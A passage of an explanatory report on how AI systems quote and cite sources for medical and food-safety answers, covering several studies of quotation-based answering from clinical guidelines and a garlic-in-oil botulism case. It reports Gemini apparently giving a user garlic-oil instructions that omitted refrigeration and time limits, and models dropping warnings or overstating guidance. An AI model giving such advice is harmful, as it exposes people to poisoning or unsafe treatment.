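4. The source passages themselves served as the extractive answer.

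Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 wrote an answer freely, without source documents, and a Google tool called Vertex then looked for sources to cite. The other was Gemini, with citations from its "Double-check response" button.

The researchers recruited 31 annotators in the US through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and admitted only people who had done well on a trial task. The annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from one to three, with the citation markers hidden. They then checked each sentence against its citations to measure citation precision and citation coverage. Precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. Coverage is the share of sentences whose own citations support every claim.

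The researchers timed each coverage judgment and divided the result by that annotator's average for quoted sentences, so slow readers didn't distort the comparison. No annotator checked citations for the same question at more than one grade, since they would have been faster the second time.

### Usefulness rose as support fell

Annotators found the answers more useful the further they moved from quotation. The rating rose by as much as 200% between the extractive answers and free writing. (On a raw scale of one to three, this would mean that every answer went from the lowest mark to the highest, so the percentage presumably refers to rescaled scores.)

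Citation coverage showed the opposite trend. The table gives the average length of each kind of answer and two error rates, calculated from the study's counts as shares of all sentences. The last column counts only unsupported sentences that had a citation.

| Answer | Average words | Sentences not fully supported | Not fully supported despite a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 9.7% | 3.1% |
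| Paraphrased | 60 | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Entailed | 33 | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 56.5% | 18.3% |
| Gemini | 48 | 83.2% | 13.5% |

Worledge and colleagues report that coverage falls by as much as half as answers become more abstractive, but rewording accounts for little of the drop. Coverage was about 90% for quoted answers and 85% for entailed ones. It fell to 76% for abstractive answers, which contain unsourced claims by design, and to 43% when GPT-4 wrote the answer first and Vertex looked for sources afterward. The order of work therefore seems to matter more than the wording. A system that chooses its quotes before writing can reword them and stay fairly close to its sources, but if it writes first, there may be no source that supports what it wrote.

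Gemini's coverage was only 15.0% by the paper's main measure, which differs slightly from the count in the table. Most of the unsupported sentences had no citation at all, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of Gemini's sentences were false. Gemini also never gave more than one citation per sentence. The researchers suggest that Google may have limited citations to keep the product fast and its pages uncluttered.

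The last column is probably the most important for readers. They can easily see that a citation is missing, but a citation that supports only part of a sentence looks the same as one that supports all of it. About one sentence in eight had a partly supporting citation in entailed answers, compared with one in 32 in quoted answers.

Checking also took longer as the wording moved away from the source. Rewording the quotes added more than 40% to the time an annotator needed to check a sentence, and some freely written answers took three times as long as quoted ones. Errors don't explain the whole difference, because the time also rose for sentences that were fully supported. Entailed answers were little more than half as long as quoted ones, but checking a whole answer took at least as long.

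One reason is that the researchers had told the annotators to trust that every quotation was exact, so the annotators only had to check its context. Ordinary users can't assume that a chatbot's quotations are exact. In the Stanford system, this trust was justified because a program, not the model, matched each quotation with the source text. Other developers could do the same with little effort.

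The quoting system also left more questions unanswered. For the two kinds of Google question, GPT-4 was told to indicate when the passages it had to quote from were insufficient. It gave no answer to 44 of 300 sampled questions, mostly because the search had found nothing adequate, compared with only four for GPT-4 without documents. The experiment didn't test this on the medical questions, because GPT-4 was told that the passages contained the answer.

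### Exact quotes with the wrong meaning

Citation errors were very rare in quoted answers. The researchers reviewed the citations that annotators had marked as wrong and confirmed only three errors among 1,383 citations. In all three, the system had taken a quote out of context.

One question was about the right to property under the Indian constitution. The answer, "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", was copied exactly from an education website. On that page, the sentence was one of the statements in a multiple-choice question, and the student had to work out which were correct. The seizure snippet failed in the same way, because it also omitted the words that showed how to read the passage.

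Words like "these" can cause this too. In the annotators' training materials, a quote about lithium begins "These uses consume more than three-quarters" and follows a sentence about extracting the metal. A reader would think "these uses" meant extraction, but in the source the phrase refers to a list of industrial products. The cough-medicine quote begins with "These medicines", so it also depends on the sentence before it.

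The other systems made more errors, and of different kinds. The researchers confirmed 23 errors among 998 citations in entailed answers, where the sentence was usually more specific than the quote. They confirmed 28 errors among 244 citations in Gemini's answers, and in three-quarters of these the source shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it.

### Why the quoted medical answers were too long

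The medical questions are the closest to the dangerous questions considered here. Of 129 quoted answers to them, 104 (about 81%) got the highest mark for usefulness, compared with 69% to 74% of quoted answers to the other three kinds of question.

Of the 25 medical answers that fell short, 80% were too long. None had an unsuitable style, which was the main complaint about the answers for third-graders. This makes sense because WebMD already writes for patients, so its sentences needed cutting more than simplifying. A paraphrase has to keep all the information, so paraphrasing didn't make the medical answers more useful. The ratings improved only at the entailed grade, where the model could leave information out.

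The question "How often should I check my blood sugar if I have diabetes?" shows what this involves. The quoted answer strings together nine quotes, about 140 words in all:

- The first two address the question. A person may need to check throughout the day, and should do so as often as their doctor advises.
- The next four explain how to prick a finger, put blood on a test strip, read the meter and record the result.
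- Two describe the A1c test, which measures average blood sugar over two to three months. A doctor does it at least twice a year, "or as often as he recommends".
- The last describes a sensor under the skin that takes a reading every five minutes.

The entailed answer has four sentences and about 70 words. It tells the reader to check their blood sugar as often as their doctor recommends, record the results, have an A1c test at least twice a year and consider a continuous monitor as an alternative. It is easier to read, and someone who follows it is unlikely to come to harm. But it omits the doctor's discretion over the A1c test and the mention of checking throughout the day, which was the only hint of how often to check each day.

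The quoted answer could have been shorter, though. The first, second and seventh quotes answer the question in about 50 words, fewer than the entailed version, and keep both details. GPT-4 chose too many quotes, and a system can fix that without rewriting any of them.

Using fewer quotes can also be dangerous, because the answer may omit a warning. Another question was which medicines can ease a child's teething pain. GPT-4 answered with two short quotes, one recommending baby acetaminophen and the other warning against ibuprofen before six months of age. It left out the next sentence on the page, "Do not use topical pain medicine that contains benzocaine", which was followed by a warning about dangerous side effects and the name of a product that contains it. A parent who read only GPT-4's answer could buy a benzocaine gel without knowing the risk.

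The teething answer would do well on every measure in the experiment. It is short, its quotes are exact and in context, and the source supports every word. Precision and coverage apply only to what an answer contains, so they cannot detect a missing warning. The paraphrased and entailed versions could not restore the warning either, because GPT-4 wrote them from the quoted answer without seeing the page.

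### Which grade for which use

Worledge and colleagues conclude that no single grade suits every use. They recommend:

- extractive or quoted answers when the stakes are high and the source text is already in a suitable form, as when a lawyer looks for legal documents or a doctor reads patient histories
- abstractive answers when the stakes are low and the task calls for new wording or ideas, such as planning a party or writing a slogan
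- paraphrased or entailed answers when the stakes are high but the text needs reworking, as when a hospital simplifies medical records for patients.

They admit that none of the five grades works well for the last group, because none offers "high verifiability and perceived utility simultaneously". Experts therefore still have to check the results.

Which group a safety question belongs to depends largely on who wrote the source. The blood-sugar question fits the first group because WebMD had already put the advice in plain language. If the only source were a guideline for specialists, the same question would move to the last group, and someone would have to trust a model's simplification. When a health agency publishes plain, self-contained sentences, everyone who builds on its pages can quote them.

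The researchers also suggest using several grades in one product. The product could use a more extractive grade for a health question than for a question about birthday parties, or it could quote the critical part of an answer and rewrite the rest, as journalists do. For paracetamol, it might quote the dose, the strength and the daily limit, then explain them in its own words. The researchers didn't test either idea, and both require a program that can recognize which questions or sentences carry the risk.

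### What the annotators could not judge

The annotators rated how useful an answer seemed, not whether it was true. They had no particular medical knowledge and, under the guidelines, judged only whether an answer was concise and seemed satisfying. A short, confident answer with the wrong dose could get the highest rating. The higher usefulness ratings for more freely written answers therefore show what readers like, but are weak evidence that such answers would help them more.

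The researchers also assumed that the sources were reliable, so a quote from an outdated dosing table would count as fully supported. They acknowledge that judging sources may take expertise.

The main results exclude sentences that don't need a citation, such as "Great question!", which the researchers identified with Google's Vertex tool. The tool also put commands in this category, including "Do not give adult cough medicine to children under age 4," although instructions like this most need a source. The researchers found the same trends when they included every sentence, so the comparison between grades holds. But a product that used the tool to decide what to cite would leave such instructions without a citation.

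Finally, nobody acted on the answers. The researchers measured how quickly paid annotators could check a citation when told to, but did not study whether citations help users notice a model's mistakes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because its participants had to decide whether AI-generated answers were right. Some had only the source PDF, some also had passages retrieved from it, and some had an explanation written by a model. Both aids made checking faster, but people who read the explanations relied more on the answers and missed more of the wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the whole document may work better for complicated ones. This supports showing people the source's own words, but these participants were also checking because it was their task, and a parent with a sick child may not check at all.

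## Systems that copy sentences from clinical guidelines

The Stanford annotators could trust every quotation because a program had matched it with the source. Other developers have built similar safeguards into tools that answer doctors' questions from clinical guidelines, the agreed instructions for diagnosing and treating a condition. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes national guidelines. Many hospitals also write their own shorter ones, with local details such as which antibiotic to try first and whom to phone.

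Guidelines suit quotation because experts have already agreed on the text and a small change in wording can change a dose. It also helps that the intended readers are health professionals, who can skip a line that doesn't apply to their patient. A worried parent may not know which lines to skip, so quotation could work less well for the public than the results below suggest.

### How software guarantees an exact quotation

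A model that copies a sentence still generates it one token at a time, and may change a word. The surest remedy is to have the model point to the text instead of writing it. A program numbers the lines of a guideline, the model outputs line numbers such as "12, 14–16", and the program prints those lines from its stored copy. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a healthcare version in which everything on a blue background is certain to be verbatim. Willison (2024) calls this kind of lookup the only way to guarantee that a model hasn't altered a text, since the quoted words never pass through the model.

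A program can also check a quotation after the model has written it, by searching the source for the same string of characters and accepting the quotation only if it finds a match. A strict search rejects quotations with harmless differences, such as a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, so developers may allow for some. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of fourteen models described earlier, Zhang and colleagues ignored differences in capital letters, spacing and similar formatting. They also accepted an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appeared in the source in the same order.

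Allowing an ellipsis is riskier. Suppose a guideline reads, "Give the drug to adults. Do not give the drug to children under 12." The quotation "Give the drug to … children under 12" would pass, because both pieces are exact and in the right order. In the study, at most 7.3% of any model's quotations relied on this allowance, and a safety product could forbid ellipses.

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tried a method that lets the model choose only tokens that continue a passage of the source while it writes a quotation, so quotations match the source exactly. The method was sometimes too strict, because the software discards an answer if the model doesn't follow the required format.

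They also tried repairing near misses. The program looks for the passage in the cited document that shares the most words with the model's version, and uses that passage if the overlap is high enough:

overlap = words in both versions ÷ words in either version ≥ 0.7

If a ten-word quotation has "45" where the source has "30", and no word repeats, the overlap is 9/11, or about 0.82, so the program prints the source's version. The quotation is then correct, but the model's own sentence above it may still contain "45".

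### What an exact quotation can still get wrong

These methods guarantee only that the wording matches the source. The quotation may still come from the wrong passage, stop before an important condition or repeat an outdated guideline.

*Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample prompt from an early line-number system that shows how easily such a system can choose the wrong line. In the sample, a doctor asks how to define a hypertensive emergency. Line 0 of the guideline defines it as very high blood pressure with new or worsening organ damage. Line 1 defines hypertensive urgency, which has no organ damage. The sample answer is "1". This may only be a slip in preparing the example for publication, but a program that received that answer would print the wrong definition word for word.

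Smaller models often choose the wrong passage even when they find the right document. When Yeginbergen and colleagues forced every quotation to be exact, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 43 out of 100 for citing the right documents on biomedical questions and only 17 for quoting the right passages. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the second depends on how many words match. The order of the documents also seems to matter, since 81.8% of the citations on those questions went to the first two of five documents.

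A program can also check a quotation only against its stored copy of the guideline. For *Verifiable by Construction*, GPT-4o transcribed the guidelines' tables and figures into text, so an "exact" quotation from a table matches the transcription. The check would still succeed if GPT-4o had misread a dose, or if the publisher had revised the guideline and nobody had updated the stored copy.

### SafeLLM: three ways to extract an answer

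Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, compared several ways of extracting answers from guidelines of different lengths:

- 96 questions on acute illness, such as kidney injury and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), used guidelines from University College London Hospital. These averaged 746 words.
- 50 questions, mostly on complications of cancer and its treatment, used guidelines from an NHS trust in Somerset. These averaged 3,153 words.
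- 500 questions used NICE guidelines, which averaged 5,224 words. GPT-4o-mini wrote these questions, and experts reviewed them.

The model first picked one guideline from a list, then followed one of these strategies:

- LINES: The model sees the guideline with numbered lines and replies with line numbers. A program prints the lines.
- COPY: The model copies the fewest lines that fully answer the question.
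- Safety: The model copies the smallest set of full sentences that answers the question. It labels each one as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.

Only LINES guarantees exact wording, since COPY and Safety depend on the model following an instruction to copy. But LINES doesn't guarantee that the model chooses the right guideline. If none on the list fits, the model's instructions are to select the closest one, so a doctor could get exact quotations about the wrong illness.

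In a fourth strategy, JuniorDoc, one model drafts an answer from memory, as a junior doctor might, and a second model copies the guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft. The reader sees only the copied sentences.

The researchers compared each system's answer with a reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the system included, and precision is the share of the system's words that were in the reference answer. The table gives recall and, in brackets, the average number of words in the system's answers.

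| Guidelines and model | LINES | COPY | Safety | JuniorDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 94% (109) | 83% (45) | 80% (45) | 87% (118) |
| London hospital, Qwen 32B | 90% (94) | 81% (40) | 76% (39) | 83% (146) |
| Somerset, GPT-OSS-120B | 57% (147) | 53% (41) | 49% (35) | 64% (223) |
| NICE, DeepSeek-V3 | 89% (223) | 86% (66) | 86% (78) | 90% (147) |
| NICE, GPT-5-mini | 94% (441) | 89% (69) | 88% (91) | 92% (193) |
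| NICE, Qwen3-235B | 85% (225) | 83% (46) | 80% (66) | 91% (96) |

LINES had the highest recall on the short hospital guidelines. JuniorDoc usually did best on the longer ones, perhaps because a draft gives the model something specific to look for. Both strategies produced much longer answers than COPY. On NICE, GPT-5-mini's LINES answers were about sixteen times as long as the reference answers, which averaged 28 words.

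COPY was clearly better on precision. On the London guidelines with GPT-OSS-120B, its precision was 79%, compared with 74% for Safety, 54% for LINES and 42% for JuniorDoc. It also had the highest F1, which balances precision and recall, at 77% against 63% for LINES. Ive and colleagues still prefer LINES because they consider a missing instruction more dangerous than an unnecessary one. That is reasonable for doctors, but whether LINES has the "strongest results" depends on which error matters more.

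The reference answers also affect the scores. The London answers are lines selected from the guidelines, which favors systems that return whole lines. Clinicians wrote the Somerset answers in their own words, so an exact copy of the right sentence can score poorly. This probably explains part of the drop in recall from London to Somerset.

Narrowing the text in advance also made the answers less complete. In one version, a search step cut the NICE material from about 5,000 words to about 835, and the model couldn't select any line the search had removed. LINES then recovered 72% to 73% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85% to 94% when it had the whole guideline.

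### What the clinicians found

Word counts can't show whether an omission matters, so three of the paper's authors, all clinicians, rated LINES and Safety answers to the 96 London questions. They had the original guidelines but not the reference answers. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of answers.

| Rating | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 60 | 49 |
| Minor omission | 8 | 18 |
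| Major omission | 0 | 16 |
| Minor addition | 22 | 12 |
| Major addition | 6 | 1 |

One in six Safety answers had a major omission, compared with none of the 96 LINES answers. This doesn't prove that the true rate for LINES is zero. If 3% of LINES answers had major omissions, a sample of 96 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

The clinicians rated 85.4% of Safety answers very relevant, compared with 69.8% for LINES, but they also rated six Safety answers and four LINES answers irrelevant. They found no major omission in those four LINES answers, which is odd because an irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the doctor needed. On the 12 questions that all three clinicians rated, they gave the same completeness rating only half the time, though most disagreements were between neighboring categories.

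The treatment of pericarditis shows how a short extract can omit important advice. Safety kept the main drug treatment, including the dose of colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug, and the advice to avoid routine steroids. It left out a stomach-protecting medicine, how to manage gut side effects, and cardiology follow-up. In the paper's paraphrase of the two answers, the three-month course of colchicine is also missing.

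A model that selects the smallest answer could treat each omitted line as optional. The main drugs alone seem to answer "What is the treatment?" A stomach-protecting medicine doesn't treat the heart, and is needed only because of another drug on the list. To find the smallest safe set of instructions, the model must therefore identify how they depend on one another, which is much harder than finding sentences about treatment.

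The prompt probably made this worse. Although the strategy is called Safety, its printed prompt only offers "safety-critical" as a label and never tells the model to include every safety-critical sentence. By contrast, the LINES prompt asks for the "MAXIMUM" number of relevant lines and tells the model to include a line when unsure. (The paper's main text describes LINES as selecting a minimal set, which is the opposite of what the printed prompt asks for.)

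LINES differs from COPY in two ways, so it may have avoided major omissions either because the model returned line numbers or because it was allowed to return more lines. The second explanation seems more likely, since returning numbers doesn't by itself help a model recognize a missing warning. Testing COPY with the more permissive instruction would help show which explanation is right.

The team's earlier chatbot gives some support for selecting generously. In *Clean & Clear*, a small Llama model also returned line numbers, for six guidelines averaging 47 lines. In automatic tests, it found every line the researchers considered relevant, but on average only 43% of the lines it returned were relevant. Seven doctors then tried it and rated 82.1% of 39 answers to set questions satisfactory for completeness, with one major omission. When they asked their own questions about a patient scenario,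 the share fell to 68.8%. Ive and colleagues suggest teaching doctors to word their questions more like the guidelines, which is hardly possible with the public.

### Rewriting the guidelines instead

*SafeLLM* presents extraction as an alternative to rewriting, but the researchers didn't run a rewriting system to compare it with. The nearest comparison is the system in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025), which writes a synthesis grounded in 300 NICE guidelines, averaging 9,611 words.

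A program splits the guidelines into 10,195 passages and gives the model the ten that best match a question. In a test with 7,901 computer-written questions, the right passage was among the ten 99.1% of the time. The model is instructed to use only those passages, and to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" if they don't help.

The prompt also includes an instruction to reproduce any relevant table with its original structure and content. This is sensible for dosing tables like the one for paracetamol, but the model still generates every cell, and the instruction can't guarantee that it copies the table correctly. Developers could get that guarantee by storing each table under an identifier and having a program print it, as LINES does with numbered lines.

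The researchers tested the system on 70 questions, with GPT-4.1-mini judging whether the passages supported each claim. Faithfulness was between 98.3% and 99.5%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Without retrieval, it ranged from 34.8% for o4-mini to 59.6% for GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 88.3% when it could search NICE's website and 99.1% when it received the ten passages, so the way a system retrieves text affects faithfulness even when the source is the same.

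These figures are much better than SourceCheckup's, probably because this system draws on one curated library and each test question needed only one guideline. As in that test, an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false.

Seven NHS clinicians rated the answers to the same 70 questions from two of the models:

| | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy, by clinicians' ratings | 96.6% | 98.7% |
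| Unsafe answers per clinician, out of 70 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The model with the higher faithfulness score gave three times as many unsafe answers as the other. Answers were rated unsafe mainly for missing details, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening, not for invented ones. Lewis and colleagues point out that their faithfulness measure, like citation coverage, can't detect omissions.

The answer with the lowest faithfulness score was correct. It concerned a thyroid guideline that listed two groups, certain adults and all children, and then gave an instruction about an extra blood test for both. The judge model treated the instruction as part of the last item, and so as applying only to children. Part of the meaning depended on the layout, as in the seizure snippet. A program that quoted only the last item and the instruction would mislead a reader in the same way.

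This system can't be ranked against LINES because the two studies used different questions and rating scales. But in both studies, the clinicians' main safety concern was what the answers left out. If the library of guidelines is good, avoiding omissions may matter more than whether the system copies or rewrites.

### Training a model to quote from memory

All of these systems need a document to quote from. Quote-Tuning, a method that Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, developed, instead trains a model to reproduce more of the text it has memorized. (This is a different team from the one behind *Verifiable by Construction*.) It works as follows:

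1. The model writes several answers to each of thousands of questions.
2. A program measures how much of each answer matches Wikipedia.
3. The program pairs an answer that matches more with one that matches less. The two must be similar in length, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer short or long answers.
4. Further training makes the model more likely to write answers like the one that matches more.

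The measure counts every run of 25 characters in the answer, including spaces:

quoting score = runs that appear in Wikipedia ÷ all runs in the answer

On questions from Google searches, training raised the score of a small model, Llama 2 7B, from 34.9% to 54.5%. When the task was to continue a passage from Wikipedia, the score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, while the share of informative ones fell from 92.0% to 89.5%.

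In one example, the question is which basketball player has won the most NBA MVP awards. Before training, the model answered LeBron James, with four, although it also said he was "followed closely by" Bill Russell, with five. After training, it correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six.

This is still free generation. Twenty-five characters is about five words, so an answer can combine fragments from unrelated pages. The sentence they form may be false even if each fragment is an exact quote. The researchers acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones. The matching program can show that a string appears in Wikipedia, but not that the page it appears on applies to the question.

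A model trained to quote from memory also goes out of date. When a health agency changes a dose, a developer can replace the document in a retrieval system the same day, but the model may keep quoting the old wording until someone retrains it. Quote-Tuning could make everyday answers easier to check, but a medicine dose needs an identifiable, current source.

### Writing the advice and attaching a quote

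*Verifiable by Construction* tests a design that falls between copying sentences and rewriting them. The model writes two or three short sentences of clinical advice in its own words and attaches a quotation from the guideline to each claim. In one proposed display, a small numbered link after each claim leads to the quotation.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the 222 questions from 74 sections of the guidelines. For each section, it wrote a request for a fact, a question about an invented patient and a question about how to discuss treatment with a patient. The table gives the results for all fourteen models. The first two columns are shares of quotations. The third is the share of claims with at least one acceptable quotation, and the fourth is the share of claims fully supported by the quoted text.

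| Model | Quotations exact | Quotations acceptable | Claims fully supported | Same, after a change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5% | 94.5% | 60.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 98.9% | 36.4% | 46.4% |
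| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.6% | 98.8% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.0% | 99.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7% | 78.8% | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.0% | 97.6% | 36.3% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.9% | 99.7% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 33.1% | 45.8% |

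Eleven of the fourteen models copied sentences almost perfectly. The other three, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash, copied less accurately and also had trouble attaching quotations to claims. For example, GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, and GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes gave none.

Claude Opus 5 copied sentences more accurately than GPT-5.4 but was worse at choosing ones that supported its claims. It fully supported half as many of its claims as GPT-5.4 did. Its own sentences were longer and so needed more evidence, but that explains only part of the gap. Among cited claims of fewer than 25 words, 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's had full support, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

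By far the most common fault was a detail in the claim that wasn't in the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. In another, GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins, but the quotation contained only the drugs' names. A careful reader would want to check both the start date and the doses.

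Less often, a model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was, for instance by turning "may consider" into "should". It might also apply advice for one group of patients to everyone, or present an association as a cause. The main judge found only two outright contradictions among thousands of claims.

The last column of the table shows the effect of a small change to the instructions. The original prompt called for a "SHORT" quotation, and the new one required a passage that supports every point in the claim. The share of claims with full support rose for thirteen of the fourteen models, by as much as 18 percentage points, while quotations became only about a quarter longer. Even with the new prompt, about one in nine of the best model's claims lacked full support.

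The percentages are approximate. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 89% of a sample of 70. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, gave every model a lower score. Repeating the test under the original prompt changed some results by about six points. Zhang and colleagues describe their setup as close to a best case, because they wrote the questions from guideline sections that contained the answers.

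### The case for plain advice with quotes beneath it

This mixed design is attractive mainly because it gives readers advice they can use and keeps the source's wording. The Stanford experiment found that a long quotation can be tiring to read, but readers who get only a summary have nothing to compare it with. If both are shown, a doctor who doubts the advice about aspirin can see at once that the quotation doesn't mention 12 weeks.

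The system can also check an answer before showing it. A program can reject quotations that don't match the source, and a second model can look for claims that go beyond the quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a repeat search found the missing evidence for 87% to 98% of the claims that were only partly supported. A product could run the same search while it prepares an answer, add the better quotation and delete any claim that still lacks support.

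The main objection is that readers may follow the advice without opening the quotation. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used comes close to encouraging this, because it requires answers to give the full clinical advice even to a reader who ignores every citation. They also cite research showing that readers often treat a citation as proof, whether or not they look at it. An exact quotation beneath a wrong sentence could therefore make the sentence more convincing.

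Automatic checks partly address this objection, because they can remove errors even if the reader never opens a quotation. Showing a medicine's dose only in the quotation, in full view, can also help, because a parent who skipped the quotation would then have no dose, which is safer than a wrong one.

Neither measure helps when both the advice and the quotation leave out a warning, such as the one about benzocaine in the teething answer. To show such a warning, the system would have to select text as broadly as LINES did, or always print the lines around the one it quotes.

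## Garlic in oil: food-safety advice and its conditions

American food-safety specialists say people can keep homemade garlic oil at room temperature only if they first soak the garlic in acid by a tested method. Otherwise, they must refrigerate the oil and throw it away after a few days. An answer that gives the room-temperature advice without the acid step, even in the specialists' exact words, could lead to botulism, a rare, sometimes fatal form of food poisoning.

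### Why garlic in oil can cause botulism

The toxin comes from *Clostridium botulinum*, a bacterium whose dormant spores may already be on the garlic. *Current Food Safety Issues of Home-prepared Vegetables and Herbs Stored in Oil* (Nummer, Schaffner and colleagues, 2011) lists four conditions for the toxin to form, and garlic in oil meets them all: spores are likely to be present, the oil keeps out oxygen, the garlic is low in acid (its pH is above 4.6), and it contains enough water. At room temperature, the spores can start to grow and produce the toxin.

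Refrigeration is a good but imperfect defense against botulism. The strains behind the known outbreaks stop growing at 10°C (50°F) or below. Other strains, mostly associated with seafood, can grow above about 3.3°C (38°F), and many refrigerators are warmer than that. Heating at home is less reliable because the toughest spores survive temperatures below the 115–121°C (239–250°F) reached in a pressure canner.

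In 1985, 37 people got botulism from a garlic-in-oil mixture a restaurant had made. After another outbreak in 1989, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered commercial garlic in oil off the shelves unless it contained an added acid. Home-bottled versions were still linked to botulism in California in 1991, Florida in 1999 and Denmark in 2003.

Nummer and colleagues warn that a person can't rely on the look or smell of the oil to detect the danger; oil that seems normal could still contain the toxin. Foodie's *The Safety Risk To Know Before Making Garlic-Infused Olive Oil*, however, describes the acid method, then tells readers to "use your senses and common sense" and watch for an off smell or a cloudy appearance.

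### The Gemini recipe

A Reddit user asked Google's Gemini how to add garlic to an olive-oil dressing without heating it, according to NEWS.am Tech's *Why you can’t blindly trust AI* (2024). Basic Tutorials' *Google Gemini* reports that the chatbot's instructions were simply to crush the cloves and put them in the oil. After three or four days, the user saw tiny bubbles rising in the jar and assumed they were part of the process. On day seven, the user searched Google and found the link between garlic in oil and botulism.

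The story rests on this one person's account, and neither outlet reports that anyone ate the oil or became ill. Neither mentions a laboratory test, so it is unknown whether the jar contained any toxin. Basic Tutorials wrongly describes the bubbles as botulinum toxin. Bubbles are a sign of gas, which many microbes produce. The user wrote that the bubbles had gone by day seven, so someone who first looked at the jar then would have had no warning.

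Basic Tutorials adds that ChatGPT advised against the idea and explained the risk when the technology outlet t3n asked it a similar question. One answer from each chatbot is not enough to compare them.

The user had asked for a method without heat, but heating the oil would not have made it safe to leave out at room temperature. The reports mention no instruction to refrigerate the jar or discard the oil after a few days, the two most important conditions.

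### The official advice

In the US, many universities run extension services, which turn research into practical advice for the public. UGA Extension (2024), the University of Georgia's service, describes two ways to flavor oil with garlic:

| | Garlic without acid | Garlic soaked in acid |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Heat the oil to 180°F (82°C), then add fresh or dried garlic | Soak chopped fresh garlic in citric acid for 24 hours, drain it, then add it to the oil |
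| Storage | Refrigerator or freezer only | Room temperature allowed |
| Time limit for safety | Discard after 4 days in the refrigerator | None given |

Penn State Extension's *How to Safely Make Infused Oils* similarly recommends refrigerating oils with fresh herbs and using them within two to four days.

University of Idaho researchers developed the acid method and published it in 2014. For garlic, it works like this:

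1. Stir 1 tablespoon of citric acid into 2 cups of water, which makes a solution of about 3%.
2. Chop peeled garlic into pieces no larger than a quarter of an inch (6 mm), and add two-thirds of a cup of it to the solution.
3. Weigh the garlic down so that it stays under the surface, and leave it for 24 hours at room temperature.
4. Drain the garlic and add one part to about ten parts of oil.

This brings the garlic to a pH of 4.2 or less, and the toughest strains of the bacterium stop growing at 4.6. The pH scale is logarithmic, so the garlic ends up at least

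10^(4.6 − 4.2) ≈ 2.5

times as acidic as it needs to be. That margin allows for some variation between batches, but it doesn't cover every change a cook might make. UGA Extension warns that changing the ratio of garlic to solution may make the oil unsafe, and that nobody has tested lemon juice or vinegar as a substitute. Oklahoma State University Extension also rules out vitamin C, which a shopper could easily confuse with citric acid. The method covers only fresh garlic, basil, oregano and rosemary, and the herbs need a different ratio.

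Few home cooks own a pH meter, so following the recipe exactly is their only assurance that the garlic is acidic enough.

### How an exact quotation becomes dangerous

Suppose a cook who has just put raw garlic in a bottle of oil asks, "Can I keep homemade garlic oil on the counter?" A program looking for the passage closest to the question could easily choose the words "they can be safely stored at room temperature" from Penn State Extension's page. The quotation would be exact and come with a link to a university, but "they" refers to oils made with acidified ingredients, and the cook couldn't tell that from the excerpt.

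Keeping the heading would help with the seizure snippet but not with this one, because this heading, "Storage of Infused Oils", seems to cover every kind of infused oil. The instructions for acidifying the garlic are in a separate list higher up the page.

West Virginia University Extension avoids the problem by putting the condition in the same sentence as the advice. Its room-temperature advice is about "the infused oils made with the acidified basil, oregano, rosemary and garlic". Some readers won't know what "acidified" means, but they can at least tell that the garlic needs some treatment first.

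Other official sentences are also risky when quoted alone. The Georgia page ends with advice to refrigerate or freeze oils for long-term storage. A cook who saw only that line might keep untreated garlic oil in the refrigerator for months, even though the limit is four days.

Sometimes the source itself omits the condition. Penn State's limit is two to four days for fresh herbs and three months for dried ones, both in the refrigerator. Oklahoma State shortens this to say that oils made by other methods must be "used within 2 to 4 days or refrigerated no more than three months". A reader could reasonably conclude that fresh garlic oil is safe on the counter for four days or in the refrigerator for three months. Even a system that quoted the whole sentence would repeat the ambiguity.

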